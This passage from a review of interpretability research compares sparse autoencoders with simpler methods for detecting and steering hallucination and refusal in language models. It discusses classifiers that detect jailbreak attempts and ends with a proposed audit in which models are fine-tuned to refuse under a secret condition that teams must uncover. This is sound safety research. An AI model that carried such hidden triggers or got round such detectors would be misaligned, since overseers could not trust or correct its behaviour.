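Neurons are already part of the model, so a researcher who uses them doesn't have to train a dictionary. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) report that fewer than 0.1 per cent of a model's neurons reliably predict hallucination, and that the same neurons are already predictive in the base model. They also causally link these neurons to over-compliance, a model's tendency to go along with requests when it shouldn't.

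Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, retested this claim on Gemma 3 4B and a medical version of the same model. They sampled ten answers to each question and kept only the questions the model got right every time or never. A classifier that gives most neurons a weight of zero then selected between 4 and 9 of Gemma's 348,160 neurons. It predicted hallucinations well on biomedical questions (AUROC 0.974), fairly well on trivia (0.811) and poorly on questions from web searches (0.628). Dropping the questions the model got right only some of the time probably raised these scores, as it may have done for the entity latents.

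Silencing the nine trivia neurons had a small effect on behaviour. Gemma's accuracy fell from 49.6 to 47.2 per cent, compared with 48.2 per cent when random neurons in the same layers were silenced. Cavus and colleagues take this as confirming that the neurons have a causal effect. But if the neurons caused wrong answers, silencing them should have raised accuracy. Because refusals were scored as wrong answers, accuracy may have fallen because the model declined more often, which would fit the over-compliance account. Counting refusals separately would show whether it did.

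Other neurons would also have worked. Of the 22 neurons that the classifier selected in Gemma across the three datasets, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with a neuron it left out. When two neurons carry nearly the same information, a classifier of this kind keeps one and drops the other more or less arbitrarily. With a penalty that instead spreads weight over correlated neurons, at most a quarter of the original selection ranked near the top.

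Many SAE latents change when an SAE is retrained on the same data. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* reports one case in which SAEs for the same layer of Llama 3 8B shared only 30 per cent of their latents.

### Classifying new kinds of input

Latents might still make better classifiers than dense probes, which use the whole residual stream and so can fit any quirk of their training examples. A classifier limited to a few meaningful latents can fit fewer quirks, so it should work better on unfamiliar inputs.

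Heindrich, Torr and colleagues tested this argument in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025). They studied answerability, which is whether a model has what it needs to answer a question. One of their unanswerable questions asks where an arrest took place when the passage only mentions the arrest. They used 2,000 questions about passages to choose the best of Gemma 2's 131,000 latents and to train a dense probe. On further questions of the same kind, the best latents were right about 80 per cent of the time and the probe about 90 per cent.

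Neither method was reliable on other kinds of question. Some latents matched the probe on a similar dataset, and a few did well on questions about celebrities, where the probe did badly. The latents did badly on yes-or-no questions. Heindrich and colleagues also found that several of the new datasets had good latents that their search had not selected. This is some evidence for SAEs, but a researcher would need labelled examples from the new dataset to find those latents, and could use them to train a new probe instead.

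In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had released *Gemma Scope*, reported a similar test of classifiers that detect harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B. They trained the classifiers on ordinary harmful and harmless requests and on some jailbreaks (wordings meant to get around a model's refusals), then tested them on different datasets with new jailbreaks.

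The dense probe had an AUROC of 0.999 on the new prompts. No single latent could fit the training examples well. About 20 latents together could, but they did noticeably worse than the dense probe on the new prompts. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed about half the gap. A dense probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction of the stream also had an AUROC about 0.05 lower on the new prompts, so the SAE had discarded some of the relevant information.

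The labels in this experiment are based on whether a request is harmful, regardless of whether the model refused it, so the results are about detecting harm and not the refusal mechanism. They fit the earlier finding that a dense probe on Llama flagged nearly all the disguised harmful requests that the model had answered.

The SAE did help reveal flaws in the original training sets. Only the harmless set contained questions, so one of the best latents for separating the sets responded to question marks. Smith and colleagues removed this and other accidental differences before making their comparison, which probably helped the dense probe as well. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simpler methods could expose such flaws about as well. A related post, *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, describes how early advantages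 for SAEs repeatedly vanished once the researchers found a strong baseline.

### Controlling behaviour

Signals that classify well can be useless for steering. The difference-in-means direction that Galeone and colleagues computed separated real from invented entities perfectly, yet adding it made Gemma refuse less often. Amplifying the SAE latent by a factor of up to 50 left refusals unchanged, and so did ablating the 500 neurons that best distinguished real from invented entities.

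A direction built from the model's vocabulary worked better. Galeone and colleagues subtracted the output-layer vectors for confident opening words, such as "The", from those for cautious ones, such as "Unfortunately". Adding this direction in layers 20 to 25 lowered the share of made-up answers about invented entities from about 70 to about 40 per cent, without causing any refusals on 50 questions about real ones. The method requires no SAE and no labelled prompts. But adding the direction makes the opening words of a refusal more likely, so its success provides little evidence about why the model refuses without this intervention.

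The failure of the difference in means seems to conflict with Che and Li's finding that a direction of this type accounted for much of the difference in refusals in the same model. Che and Li read and edited the residual stream at the name, in layer 15. Galeone and colleagues read it at the last token of the prompt, where the next word has more influence. Where researchers intervene may therefore matter more than how they find the direction.

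Galeone and colleagues also measured the angle between their cautious-word direction and a refusal direction built the same way from words such as "cannot". The cosine similarity was 0.12 in Gemma 2 2B and between 0.12 and 0.20 across four models, and training the base model for chat barely changed it. They conclude that the gap between detection and control originates in pretraining. But the word lists overlap. "I" is on the positive side of both directions and "The" on the negative side of both, while "It" is on opposite sides. If every word had a vector of the same length, perpendicular to all the others, the lists alone would give:

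cosine = (1/20 + 1/20 − 1/20) ÷ √(10/25 × 8/16) ≈ 0.11

The measured value is almost the same, so it probably reflects the choice of words more than any property of the models. The steering failures are better evidence of a gap.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on a much larger scale, using 500 concepts and two sizes of Gemma 2. For detection, a method had to recognise text containing the concept. For steering, a language model scored each reply 0, 1 or 2 on each of three criteria, which were including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a single zero gives zero.

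| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | Not tested |
| SAE latent chosen by its published label | 0.695 | 0.165 |

For detection, most of the SAE's deficit came from inaccurate published labels, since choosing latents with labelled examples nearly closed the gap. Counting words did about as well, so the task depended largely on vocabulary. For steering, better selection of latents didn't help, and asking for the concept in the prompt worked best. The linear probe was one of the best detectors but steered worse than the latents.

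In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) dispute the steering result. They matched latents to the tags users gave to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, then kept the 50 best matches per site and tuned the steering strength for each. On several sites, these latents steered about as well as a light form of fine-tuning had in *AxBench*, though less well than prompting. This shows that some latents steer well, but not that an SAE is likely to contain a good latent for a concept chosen in advance, because Jørgensen and Hansen chose concepts that the SAE already represented well. Their difference-in-means figures also come from *AxBench*, which used other concepts.

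*Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) reports a small advantage for sparse latents. The method adjusts latents by gradient ascent to steer replies towards one of six levels of thinking, such as understanding or evaluating, and it scored highest on five of them. At the "understand" level, it reached 0.950, compared with 0.907 for the same kind of optimisation without latents and 0.752 for a method that adds an average difference. Most of the gain over the average-difference method at that level therefore came from the optimisation.

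Steering with latents can also damage a model's other abilities. Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, tested a commercial tool that selects and adjusts SAE latents to match a written description, such as "be funny". They applied 14 descriptions to 171 exam questions. In Llama 8B, the tool changed the style of the replies more than prompting did (3.3 against 3.0 out of 5), but accuracy was only 46 per cent, compared with 66 per cent for prompting. In Llama 70B, accuracy was 73 per cent with the tool and 87 per cent with prompting. The study had no difference-in-means baseline, so we can't tell how much of the harm came from using latents and how much from steering in general.

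A steering direction can also be effective without being made up of the latents a researcher would expect. In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla broke down steering vectors for 950 concepts into SAE latents. The latent for the intended concept was among the top 20 at most 0.4 per cent of the time, no more often than chance. The vectors with the largest effects on behaviour were nearly perpendicular to the matching latents. Poor labels could explain some of these misses, given how much they hurt detection in *AxBench*. The result also fits the finding that three quite different directions could all make Qwen3-1.7B begin a refusal.

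None of these large comparisons measured refusal. For refusal, Che and Li made the most direct comparison of a latent with a difference in means at ordinary values. The difference in means had the larger effect in most of their tests.

### The case for discovering unknown concepts

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that tests like these use SAEs for the wrong job. SAEs lose in tests where the concept is specified in advance and the method has to detect it or steer with it. The paper's main example for detection is Kantamneni and colleagues' set of 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. SAEs succeed in tasks where the method has to find a concept that nobody has specified, so Peng and colleagues recommend using them for that purpose.

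Peng and colleagues' main example concerns news headlines. Researchers trained an SAE on numerical representations of headlines, selected the latents that predicted how many readers each headline attracted, and turned the latents' labels into hypotheses. This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than asking a language model or using topic models. Peng and colleagues also cite the Claude 3.5 Haiku study, which found that the model chose a rhyming word before writing the line that led up to that word.

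Discovery also doesn't require perfect latents. A latent that misses half the headlines about protests would be a poor classifier, but it can still lead researchers to the right hypothesis, which they can then check by having people or another model label the headlines.

A latent can only suggest a concept that the dictionary contains, however, and that depends on the SAE's training data. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* compares two SAEs for the small chat model Qwen 1.5 0.5B, each with 32,768 latents, one trained on web text and the other on chat conversations. A single latent from the chat SAE reconstructed the model's refusal direction better than 32 latents from the web SAE.

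The chat SAE's best latent fired at the end of harmful requests, just before a refusal. Ablating its direction at every layer and token stopped refusals slightly better than ablating the difference-in-means direction. The closest latent in the web SAE fired on words such as "bomb" and "terrorists" and was less effective. A researcher with only the web SAE might have concluded that the model represents harmful subjects but has no separate latent for refusal.

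This comparison covers only one small model and one SAE of each type, but it gives some support to both SAEs and simpler methods. A suitable SAE contained a latent that controlled refusal as well as the refusal direction did. But the researchers could recognise the web SAE's failure only because they had already computed the refusal direction as the difference between two averages.

Smith and colleagues made basic SAE research a lower priority after seeing their own results and similar ones elsewhere, but they still recommended SAEs for exploring puzzling behaviour. They did not settle why the latents had done badly. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or the SAEs may have failed to learn the concepts that make it up.

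### The labels were available from the start

Peng and colleagues' argument does not apply to most of the work on refusal. Ferrando and colleagues sorted names into known and unknown before they looked at any latents, and Yeo and colleagues began with harmful and harmless prompts. Because the researchers supplied the concept in both studies, they could have immediately subtracted one group's average activations from the other's. Yeo and colleagues did this and used the result to shortlist their latents.

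Researchers can interpret any direction by reading the passages that most activate it, so this technique is not unique to SAE latents, although defenders of SAEs can argue that it makes latents easier to interpret. Ferrando and colleagues used it to learn that their uncertainty latent responds to undisclosed facts. Smith and colleagues note that Kantamneni and colleagues found flaws in a dataset by using it on a linear probe.

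Studies using SAEs separated the detection of harm from refusal, but Zhao and colleagues did the same without an SAE. Researchers also compared difference-in-means directions and found that different kinds of refusal share a component, although they needed SAE latents to propose what it contains.

Simpler methods would probably have worked as well as the SAEs, and sometimes better, for detecting the signal, classifying with it and controlling refusals.

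### What the labels did not provide

Prompts labelled harmful or harmless can yield a refusal direction, but the labels don't show which topics in a request activate it. The latents in *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* suggested such topics, including greetings, which made refusal less likely. Nobody had labelled prompts for greetings, so a researcher who only compared labelled prompts would have had to think of testing them.

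A language model could now write thousands of candidate topics and examples of each, which reduces this advantage. Wu and colleagues built a supervised dictionary this way, with a difference-in-means direction for each of 16,000 concepts. But they took their list of concepts from the labels of SAE latents, so their work doesn't show that a list written without an SAE would have included the same concepts.

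Haiku's default refusal is a better example, because a contrast between known and unknown names would have hidden it. Subtracting two averages removes whatever the two sets have in common. With the earlier made-up activations for Michael Batkin (unknown) and Michael Jordan (known), the subtraction gives:

| Group | Batkin | Jordan | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Unknown name | 2 | 0 | 2 |
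| Known answer | 0.5 | 2 | −1.5 |

The assistant group disappears from the difference, although it supplies most of the push towards refusal. The difference also merges the other two groups into one direction, so we can't tell from it that one group excites the "can't answer" features while the other inhibits them.

A different contrast, between conversations and plain text, could have revealed the default refusal, and Haiku's guess about Batkin in plain text was already a reason to try that contrast. The features added two proposed routes, one by which the conversation format leads to refusal and another by which a familiar name blocks it.

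An account of a mechanism needs parts and the connections between them, and a single direction provides neither. Neurons and attention heads could serve as the parts without training an additional model, but a diagram built from neurons with mixed meanings would be hard to read. SAEs, and especially transcoders, have their clearest advantage in producing this kind of account.

It is less certain whether the parts are the right ones. The latents for grammatical agreement passed Che and Li's tests, but the entity latents in Gemma did not, so a candidate part should be included in an explanation only after it has passed similar tests.

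### An experiment to decide between the methods

Researchers could settle the question by planting a mechanism in a model and asking separate teams to find it:

1. Fine-tune several copies of a small chat model so that each declines questions about unfamiliar names only under a secret extra condition. One copy might decline only when the question asks for a date, and another only when it mentions a profession.
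2. Give every team the same list of known and unknown names, the same time and the same computing budget. Some teams may use SAEs and transcoders. Others may use difference-in-means directions, probes, neurons, patching and contrasts that a language model suggests. A third group sees only the model's replies.
3. Ask each team to name the condition, to list the components that detect it, and to predict how refusals will change when the components' values move between matched prompts.
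4. Have an independent group make those swaps at ordinary values, with new names and with the same number of directions for each team. For the SAE teams, repeat the test with SAEs trained from other random starts and on other text.

If the teams without SAEs found the condition as often and as quickly, and their components did as well in the swaps, SAEs would be unnecessary for mechanisms of this kind. If the SAE teams did better on both counts, and retrained SAEs gave similar components, the latents would have contributed something that labels could not. If the SAE teams named the right condition but listed components that failed the swaps, SAEs would be useful for generating ideas, but researchers would still need another method to describe the mechanism. The third group is necessary because people might be able to find the condition by asking enough questions, without access to the model's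 activations.

Fine-tuning might produce a simpler mechanism than ordinary training does. The teams should therefore also study an unmodified model and predict its refusals on kinds of questions they haven't seen, such as questions about people about whom the model gets only some facts right.
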